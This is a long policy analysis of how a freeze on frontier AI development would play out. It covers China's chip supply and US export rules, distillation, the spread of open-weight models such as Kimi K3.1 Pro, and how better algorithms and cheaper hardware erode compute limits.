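China has much more computing power than Huawei could have supplied. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. Grunewald judged in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026) that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's computing power.

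China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a likely sign of smuggling. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, found that restricted chips also reach China through purchases by universities. America has controlled these sales since 2022, so a government that relies on export controls during a freeze should expect some chips to get through. But Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China will make that year, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

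Renting chips was easier than smuggling them because they never had to enter China. Chinese companies used Nvidia hardware in data centers abroad. According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments.

Exporters now need a license for advanced AI chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (chip speed adjusted for arithmetic precision), or about 760 H100s. A training run the size of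 Kimi K3's would take well over a year on so few chips. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American buyers.

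Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If releases came a year apart and each brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would advance half as fast, and a leading developer could pause for twice as long before a rival slowed that much caught up.

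That estimate assumes a complete loss of access. The rule is only weeks old, BIS is still taking comments on it, and Chinese companies might get licenses or rent clusters below the threshold. Moonshot's releases are also an imperfect measure of China's progress, since other Chinese developers may depend less on rented chips.

A freeze could weaken the chip controls, though. American companies that stopped training would need fewer chips, so Nvidia would have more to sell and a strong reason to lobby for sales to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China with no exports, but less than four times as much if Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of one of its best chips. Chinese laboratories would then have supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost. If the American government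 froze development and relaxed the controls to compensate Nvidia, it would therefore speed up China's AI development.

### What China learns from American models

Chinese developers also depend on distillation, which gives a developer some of a stronger model's ability without most of the research and computing behind it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of distilling American models. Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere do it too, but OpenAI and Anthropic now try to block it.

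Safeguards against distillation seem to work to some extent. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One source told The Business Times that better safeguards were part of the reason, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the same two pressures on the whole industry.

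If Chinese laboratories advance partly by copying American models, an American freeze would give them no new ones to copy and might slow China as well. In that case, the usual assumption that China would continue at full speed would be too pessimistic. But the slowdown would come late, because existing American models would stay in use during a freeze and Chinese developers could keep distilling them until they caught up.

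Suppose China starts six months behind, advances at America's old speed while it has American models to copy, and moves at half that speed afterwards. It would catch up after six months, and two years into the freeze it would be ahead by nine months of progress at the old speed. If it never slowed down, it would be 18 months ahead. If American companies blocked all copying from the first day, China would need a year to catch up and would be six months ahead after two years. So if China depends this much on copying, its lead would be much smaller, but it would overtake the United States later only if American companies also protected their models.

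The figure of one half is invented. Z.AI's delay is evidence that distillation matters to one company, but it gives little idea of how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A freeze would also affect the movement of people between the two countries. Chhabra points out that many researchers in American AI are Chinese nationals, and some of them would probably go home if the United States made their work illegal.

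### Progress without the leader

Chinese developers have methods of their own. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that a shortage of chips probably prompted many of the innovations that Chinese companies have since shared publicly. That is plausible but hard to prove, because laboratories with plenty of computing power also benefit from saving it.

The clearest example is Meituan, a Chinese company best known for delivering food. It says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, which cuts the computing required by a factor of 33. It also stores common patterns of text in memory so the chips do not have to recalculate them each time. Cunningham found Meituan's account technically feasible and estimated that the final training run took about 33 days, but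 Meituan has not disclosed how long it took or how often the hardware failed.

LongCat performs well below the leading models, so it does not prove that China can build a frontier system this way. Cunningham adds that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best developers, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

DeepSeek has nevertheless improved a model without a new run of that kind. Its summer update to V4-Flash kept the same design and size, and all the gains came from additional post-training. DeepSeek says the updated model substantially outperforms an earlier preview of its larger model on several coding and agent tests. Z.AI similarly says that GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times as large. Both companies are describing their own products, but the direction is consistent with LongCat's.

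AI systems that help with research could matter more than any of these methods. China would not need American models once its own were good enough for this work, which would suit its hardware relatively well. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascend chips in training large models, but only three to five in running them. Research agents spend most of their time running models, and so does reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating possible answers and scoring them. Cunningham also estimates that the Ascend 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, and China has spare electricity.

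The chip shortage still matters, because agents that propose more experiments need chips to run them, and a chip running an agent can't serve customers. But a rival whose research was becoming automated might speed up during a freeze, just as it ran out of American models to copy. If chip controls held, China would probably advance more slowly for the first year or two than the United States does now. Its pace after that is very hard to predict.

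### What Beijing wants

Chinese leaders speak of AI as both a danger and a field of competition. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for early-warning and emergency-response systems to keep AI controllable. But Chhabra also quotes him conceding a shortage of "basic theory and key core technologies" at that session and telling officials to "firmly seize the initiative in AI".

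China's draft export controls of October 2026 suggest that it would keep competing in AI. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one aim, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The controls would restrict who gets the technology without limiting how capable Chinese companies can make it, and a government that expected to stop advancing AI soon would have less reason to write them.

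Diplomacy has not changed the course of either the US or China so far. In June, Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). After the industry called for pacing in September, fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). No joint slowdown has followed. The US tightened its chip controls instead, and by December 4, Nanos, Patel and Sherman had written in *No Red Flags* (2026) that "the US has begun escalating".

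There is still a good argument that China should want a mutual halt. A state that is losing a race has good reason to end it, and the November rule makes China more likely to fall further behind. A halt on more capable models would also give Huawei and SMIC time to catch up. If China kept building chip factories while neither side trained anything new, its hardware disadvantage would be much smaller after a long freeze. Ferguson also favors a détente, but because an unregulated race is dangerous for both powers, and would model it on the arms control that followed the nuclear crises of the early 1960s.

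A halt would keep China in second place for as long as it lasted. The United States would still have better models and far more chips to run them on. Chinese officials who already see export controls as an attempt to hold their country back might see a freeze as another. Its effect on China would depend largely on whether the agreement limited chips as well as models. China would gain most from a treaty that did not limit chipmaking, so the United States would probably refuse one.

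An unconditional American freeze is a poor test of either view about a treaty, because China would get the American halt without giving up anything in return and could use the time to catch up. China would stop only if its leaders thought the technology too dangerous to build even with no competitor ahead of them, and very little that Beijing has done suggests they think so.

### Whether anyone else could

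Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. That belief is less convincing for a machine that needs thousands of scarce chips than for an idea.

France, India, Japan, South Korea and the richer Gulf states could all afford to develop a model like Kimi K3. On Cunningham's figures, the final training run takes about 250,000 GB300-days, where one GB300-day is one chip running for a day. If the whole program takes five times as much computing, about 3,400 chips could finish it in a year. At roughly $40,000 each, which is Epoch AI's price for the comparable B300, the chips would cost about $140 million, before buildings, networking and staff. These countries could afford several times that if the program went badly.

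They would also need people who know how to do it. France has Mistral, which Ferguson calls really the only European AI company. Mistral's most advanced model ranked 114th on one public leaderboard in June. France also has plenty of nuclear power, so cheap electricity and a leading domestic AI company are evidently not enough to reach the frontier. India has many software engineers but imports its advanced chips.

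South Korea is probably the best placed of these countries. Samsung and SK Hynix make the high-bandwidth memory that China lacks, and Samsung also makes advanced processors. But the country's factories need ASML's machines and American design software. Japan supplies materials and equipment to chipmakers everywhere, but its AI developers rely on Nvidia, whose chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan. A coalition of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could therefore cut off any single member, or any outsider except China.

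The Gulf states have money and energy but need Washington's permission to buy advanced chips. The November rule restores license requirements for groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Russia is worse off because it has no advanced chip industry and belongs to the same embargoed group as China, so the limits on remote access apply to its companies too. It would have to smuggle chips or get them from China, which has none to spare.

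After a cutoff, these countries could still use the chips they already own. Several of them could probably train something like Kimi K3 within a year or two of an American freeze. But they would need a growing supply of chips to pass the best American models, and the United States and its allies could deny them that supply. So if another country builds the technology in the next several years, it will most likely be China.

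American companies could change this by moving abroad. If a freeze applied only to work done in the United States, OpenAI or Google might continue in Abu Dhabi or Paris, bringing expertise those places lack. Current law makes such a move fairly easy to some countries. The November rule requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia or Brazil, for example, but generally exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. A freeze that kept this exemption and did not cover American companies' work abroad would create the capable outsiders most likely to undermine it.

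## What open-weight models keep available after a freeze

A country without enough chips to train a frontier model can still download one. On November 4, 2026, Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of Kimi K3, on the website Hugging Face for anyone to run independently, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A freeze that began a week later would have come too late to stop people from getting that model.

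### Why nobody can recall a released model

A model's weights are numbers that its developer adjusted during training and stored in files. The developer of a closed model keeps those files on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. It can change the model, cut off a customer or switch the model off, and a government can order it to do so. People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers without a connection to the developer. Moonshot could delete its page, and Hugging Face could remove every copy on its site, but neither could delete the files on other people's disks.

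Altered copies spread too. Nvidia distributes a version of Kimi K3 in its own number format, and a group called QuantTrio offers a compressed version, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, that fits on a single server.

A ban on use would still change who used these models. Cloud companies and hospitals would drop an outlawed model, while a secretive laboratory or a foreign state could keep using it. A freeze doesn't outlaw existing models, so the inability to recall them would matter most if the freeze later became a ban on use.

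People who have a model's weights can change the model as well as query it. For example, developers may run Kimi K3 locally, modify it, and fine-tune it, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Fine-tuning is a short round of post-training that adapts a model to a task or to private data.

Holders can also distill the model into a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic try to block customers from doing this with their closed models, but nobody can block someone who holds the weights. Holders can also record the probability the model gives each possible next word, which teaches the new model more than the finished text would. Distillation mostly passes on ability that already exists, often to smaller models that cost less to run. Holders would need further training or new research to get past the level at which a freeze began, and the model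 can help with the research by writing code and running experiments.

### Downloading and running

A model is much easier to download than to run. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which is the same size, to work with 4-bit weights, and Willison gives the size of its published files as 1.56 terabytes. The extra 0.16 terabytes is presumably scaling factors and a few parts stored more precisely. One ordinary hard drive can hold the files, and a connection of one gigabit per second can download them in about three and a half hours.

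To answer at a useful speed, the model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to AI chips. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of this memory. At $40,000 per chip, roughly Epoch AI's price for the B300, the chips alone would cost:

| Setup | Size of weights | B300 chips | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest chips that hold the weights at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 20 | $800,000 |
| Fewest chips that hold the weights at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 5 | $200,000 |
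| One eight-chip server, at 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 8 | $320,000 |
| Smallest setup Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 | 1.4 TB | 64 | $2.6 million |

Five chips would leave almost no memory for the text the model is working on, so eight is a more realistic minimum. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more because the model runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. QuantTrio's compressed version needs only eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips, but compressing a model that much usually reduces its accuracy somewhat.

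A university or a mid-sized company could therefore run a private copy, and most governments could run many. Serving a whole country is much harder. Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers to Kimi because it ran short of computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs an average of $1.58 per task on an internal software engineering test reported in Amazon's announcement of its own open model (Amazon, 2026). At that price, a million tasks a day would cost almost $580 million a year.

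Released weights preserve a model's abilities, but the supply of chips limits how many people benefit from them. Chips also wear out, so open models would stay useful through a freeze of several decades only if factories kept making hardware that could run them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If all AI development stopped tomorrow, the public would still have the best open model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To estimate the lag in months, it took the best open model available on each day from January 1 to May 28 and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better.

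This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI requires the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The 8-point gap fits the six-month figure better, because OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

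*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of individual open-weight releases. For each one, it counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first scored as high on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's new model, Ergo, was 175. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a strong open model appears, so the date of a freeze could change the lag by months.

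Both analyses may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a study on the forum LessWrong, separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. For each of 17 benchmarks, it measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. Across about 110 such measurements, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

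Some of the gap on private benchmarks may be an artifact of testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can slightly degrade their performance, and OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the benchmarks. The study also seems to predate Kimi K3. However, it suggests that the gap is even wider in real work because closed developers learn more from paying customers, though it labels this as speculation.

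Amazon's tests also show a larger gap on unfamiliar work. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest model, scored 75.2. On software tasks that Amazon had kept out of its training data, Kimi scored 58.6, while the three current closed models scored between 78.7 and 85.3. On very long tasks, Kimi scored 13.1 and the closed models scored between 44.9 and 72.6. Amazon designed these tests, and its own model, Ergo, beat Kimi on them, so they may favor Ergo. But that gives Amazon no obvious reason to exaggerate the closed models' lead over both.

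An open model that scores far below the best closed models may be only a few months behind them. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April and which had recently been one of the best closed models, scored only 7.3 on the very long tasks, well below Kimi. Closed models had since improved so quickly that a model a few months behind could be much less useful for a long project.

All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. Epoch AI points out that leading closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable systems for safety or competitive reasons. Open developers have unreleased models too, and Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights. But the closed companies have more computing power and stronger reasons to keep a model internal, so the true gap is probably larger than any of the measured gaps.

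A reasonable guess is that open models are about three months behind the best closed models on familiar tasks and six to ten months behind on unfamiliar ones. If a freeze stopped everyone now, the public would keep open models roughly as good as the best closed ones of early to mid-2026, and better than those at routine coding.

### Whether ability would keep rising

Holders of a released model can change it through further training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is the same base model as Kimi K3 with what Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls "substantially larger post-training compute". For this post-training, Moonshot used reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

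On Moonshot's own tests, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3%, while the score on long coding tasks rose only from about 56% to 61% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot also reported 65.7% on the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind Claude Opus 5.5. Amazon, a competitor, ran the same benchmark and got 63.3%, so that claim holds up fairly well.

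By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3 matched the closed frontier of late April when Moonshot released its weights on July 27. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days later and matched the closed frontier of September 1. Further training of the same base model had thus produced as much progress in 100 days as the closed developers had made in 131. On December 3, the best closed model on sale was at most 93 days of progress ahead of K3.1 Pro. A further gain of that size would take an open model past it, and therefore past the level at which a freeze would have stopped everyone.

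That projection is optimistic, because each further round of training may bring smaller gains and open models trail closed ones by more on unfamiliar work. Moonshot also had its original data, staff and chips, whereas most holders would have only the weights.

Moonshot has not said how much computing the step took, but Epoch AI has estimates for two earlier Chinese models. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3. V3.2, released a year later, brought the total to 4.2 × 10²⁴, 27% more, and raised the score on the Capabilities Index from 133 to 146. Moonshot used 93% more computing to get from Kimi K2 to K2.5, which raised the score from 141 to 148. DeepSeek's 13-point gain is larger than the average gap between open and closed models. Part of DeepSeek's gain came from having the model reason at length before answering, which also makes it more expensive to run.

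Applying the same percentages to Kimi K3 gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to train it further. Cunningham estimates that its base run took the equivalent of 250,000 GB300-days, so an extra 27% would be about 68,000 GB300-days and an extra 93% about 233,000. A thousand GB300 chips, which cost roughly $40 million, could do that in two to eight months. It would probably take longer, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than a base run and some attempts would fail. Many companies and most governments could still do this, and a thousand chips are much easier to hide than a cluster of 50,000.

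Skill may be a bigger obstacle than hardware. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot's reinforcement learning for Kimi K3 used 51 million small virtual machines, in which the model practiced tasks and received scores. Moonshot has published the software that runs these machines, along with other parts of its infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). A newcomer would still have to write good practice tasks and find reliable ways to score them, or hire people who already know how.

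The models can do some of this work themselves. Moonshot AI says an early version of its Kimi K3 model did most of the team's work on optimizing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. The finished model took about two hours to reproduce an astrophysics result that would typically take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the model a score of 36.6 on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can post-train another model. The card lists scores of 41.4 for Claude Fable 5 and 34.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

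Newer closed models are much better assistants than open-weight ones. In Amazon's comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 29.6 on FrontierML, a test of machine-learning work, while the current closed models scored between 42.9 and 57.5. Researchers with only open weights would have a weaker assistant than the frozen companies had, but a better one than anyone had a year earlier.

Further training can probably improve an existing open-weight model only so far. DeepSeek replaced V3 with a new base model after 16 months, and Moonshot replaced K2 after 12. Neither company would have paid for a new base model if training the old one further had worked as well. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing as K2's did, and post-training K2 could not have produced all of that improvement. After a freeze began, people could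 probably keep improving existing open-weight models for about a year. Further gains would require training a new base model, which gets cheaper as methods and chips improve.

A freeze would outlaw even this smaller rise wherever it applied. Under a unilateral freeze, laboratories in other countries could still openly train K3.1 Pro further, and a state such as France or India could start from Moonshot's work instead of spending a year or two on its own base model.

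### Whether companies would keep publishing

Releases after a freeze would matter more than the models already in circulation, and they depend on whether publishing weights is still profitable. Alibaba recently changed its mind about publishing its largest models. In August it released the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, the first open-weight model in its Max line, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the company launched Qwen4-Max, which is the same size, and kept its weights closed. Alibaba plans to publish only the smaller Qwen4 models.

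Alibaba's announcement doesn't mention releasing the Max weights, and money is a plausible reason for withholding them. The new model cut the cost of a task on Alibaba's internal office-work test from $4.43 to $1.67. Alibaba says it also outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). If Alibaba had published the weights, any cloud company could have sold the same model just as cheaply.

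Moonshot still publishes its best model but weakens some of its abilities first. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not advance what freely available systems can do. A version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in Moonshot's internal hacking test, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the released version kept most of the improvement. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for an open model from DeepSeek.

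Moonshot had to make this choice before publication because it could not correct a mistake afterwards. A company that sells access to a closed model can add a safeguard the day after it discovers a problem. As open models grow more capable, their makers will probably withhold more, by removing abilities or keeping whole models closed.

Other companies release model weights because they make their money elsewhere. Amazon released Ergo's weights on December 1 and said customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and customize it with their own data. Customers had asked in particular for an open model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). Amazon also sells computing, and although anyone can download Ergo, its fastest mode runs on Amazon's own chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward,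 2026) reports that this mode produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 in Amazon's standard service. Nvidia has a similar reason to adapt Kimi K3, since free models help sell chips.

Demand for open models is strong because closed ones are expensive to use at scale. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), and companies worried about such bills are looking at cheaper open models. Governments also want systems that a foreign company can't switch off.

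However, demand alone does not pay for training. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that economics fully determines the supply of open models. In his view, Chinese laboratories need to be seen keeping up with the frontier to attract investors and users, and publishing strong models helps. He expected some to have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, which would affect their models three to nine months later. Alibaba's decision fits this view, although Alibaba is a large company with other income and could afford to publish.

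A global freeze might reduce releases from companies that make their money by selling access to their models, even if the law allowed them to publish what they already had. A developer gives up little by publishing a model that will be out of date in six months. If nobody could legally build a better one, the same model might bring in revenue for years, and its owner would have much more reason to keep it closed. Amazon and Nvidia would lose less by publishing, because they could still sell the computing needed to run the models.

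Under a freeze by the United States alone, Amazon could not publish anything more capable than today's models, so better open models would have to come from abroad, mainly from China. Chinese companies now use open releases to win attention from stronger American competitors. As they overtook those competitors, they would have less need to release their best models openly. They might then release fewer open models, leaving people in the United States to buy access from them if the US government allowed it.

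Lambert thinks governments could not stop the spread of open models by law. If the United States banned open models above some amount of training compute, he argues, another state would eventually train and release them, and they would enter the American market with less oversight. This is a strong objection to a ban by one country, but a weaker one to a ban by a coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips. Few states besides China could then keep producing models near the frontier, and China might decide to stop releasing them openly. An agreement that included China would remove the most likely publisher, though its members would still have to decide what to do about the weights already released.

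## How better algorithms and cheaper chips erode a compute limit

Further training can improve a released model for perhaps a year. After that, anyone who wants a more capable system has to train a new one. The usual proposal for preventing this is a compute limit, and how long it works depends on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls.

Suppose the requirement halves every h months. A system that now needs k times the limit will fit under it after

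h × log₂(k) months.

For a system that needs 100 times the limit, log₂(k) is 6.64, so the system fits under the limit after about 4.4 years if h is 8 months and about 13 years if h is 24 months. A hundredfold gap is realistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times a limit of 10²⁴.

A compute limit equal to today's largest training run would be weaker than one set below it, because developers could immediately use any better method to train a more capable system. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall as fast as methods improve, which is why some proposed treaties would lower their limits over time.

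### How fast methods have improved

The best-known estimate of h comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using results on three standard collections of text. Each result gives a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. In the usual scaling law, loss depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

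loss = A/N^α + B/D^β.

Ho and colleagues treated newer models as if they had more parameters (N) and training data (D) than they really did, and looked for the growth rate of this adjustment that best fitted the observed results. They found that the training compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that range, better algorithms would close a hundredfold compute gap in 2.5 to 8 years.

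Developers usually adopted better methods and larger models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The study also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, a co-author, has since called that assumption clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho cites a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, and admits that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

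Most newer estimates are faster, though. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, and its main method gives a gain of about 6× a year. A cruder method gives a median of 10× but a range from 2× to 400×, and the researchers consider it quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a halt, tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the slowest of these estimates, 2.1× a year, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They ran experiments instead of relying only on published results.

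Ho's best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though Ho suggests that this guess could easily change.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time (months) | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 2.0 |
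| MIRI | 60× | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a better method. A developer can use distillation to reach an existing level of ability with very little compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Within a year or two, distillation can bring the compute needed for today's abilities below a limit, but it can't do the same for the new abilities that a freeze is mainly meant to prevent. The lower rates in the table are probably a better guide for those new abilities.

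Ho thinks much of the gain has come from better training data. Companies already spend billions of dollars on data, and they could keep doing so under a compute limit.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

A better algorithm may help large models much more than small ones. If most algorithmic improvements are like that, a compute limit would slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models. They removed recent improvements from a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The measured combined gain was 7.9×, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

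Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to figures Ho quotes from the study. Extrapolated to the size of typical leading models in 2023, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360×. The switch to transformers accounts for 352× of this, a better balance between model size and training data for another 3.7×, and everything else for only 2.6×. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that measure the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been only about 20×.

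A developer under a compute limit cannot train at larger scales, so a new design would give it a one-time gain but no further gains from scaling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two extreme cases. In the conventional model, ability is the product of the quality of methods, A, and training compute, T. Doubling A therefore raises ability as much as doubling T, and a limit on T alone cannot hold ability down. At the other extreme, better methods raise ability only while T is larger than A, so a fixed limit on T caps ability.

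The truth probably lies in between, but the evidence for a ceiling is thin. Gundlach and colleagues trained no models above about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so they extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. Their study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Ho points out that AI improved over the following years even when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. An h of 24 months is therefore plausible under a strict limit, but nobody has measured it.

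### What cheaper chips add

A training run that exceeds a FLOP limit violates it regardless of what the chips cost. But cheaper chips let more developers afford to train right up to the limit, or to exceed it if they are outside the law's reach or willing to break the law.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the average over six decades at about 1.5 times. At those rates, the price of computing halves every 20 to 32 months. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the price of Nvidia's best data-center chips rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, or about fortyfold in total. Computing still became cheaper because the chips' performance rose faster than their price.

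Better algorithms and cheaper chips together reduce the cost of training faster than either does alone. If algorithms halve the compute requirement every 8 months and the price of computing halves every 24, then the cost of a given ability halves every 6 months, because 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6. A system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million after 3.3 years. If algorithms instead take 24 months to halve the compute requirement, the cost halves every 12 months and reaches $10 million after 6.6 years. Only a few companies and governments can spend $1 billion on a project, but thousands of organizations could find $10 million.

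Matthew Barnett made a similar calculation in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* for a hypothetical international ban that raised the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, or roughly tenfold. Undoing that increase takes 3.3 halvings. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so cheaper hardware alone would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. If algorithms also improved at Ho and colleagues' rate, it would take less than two years.

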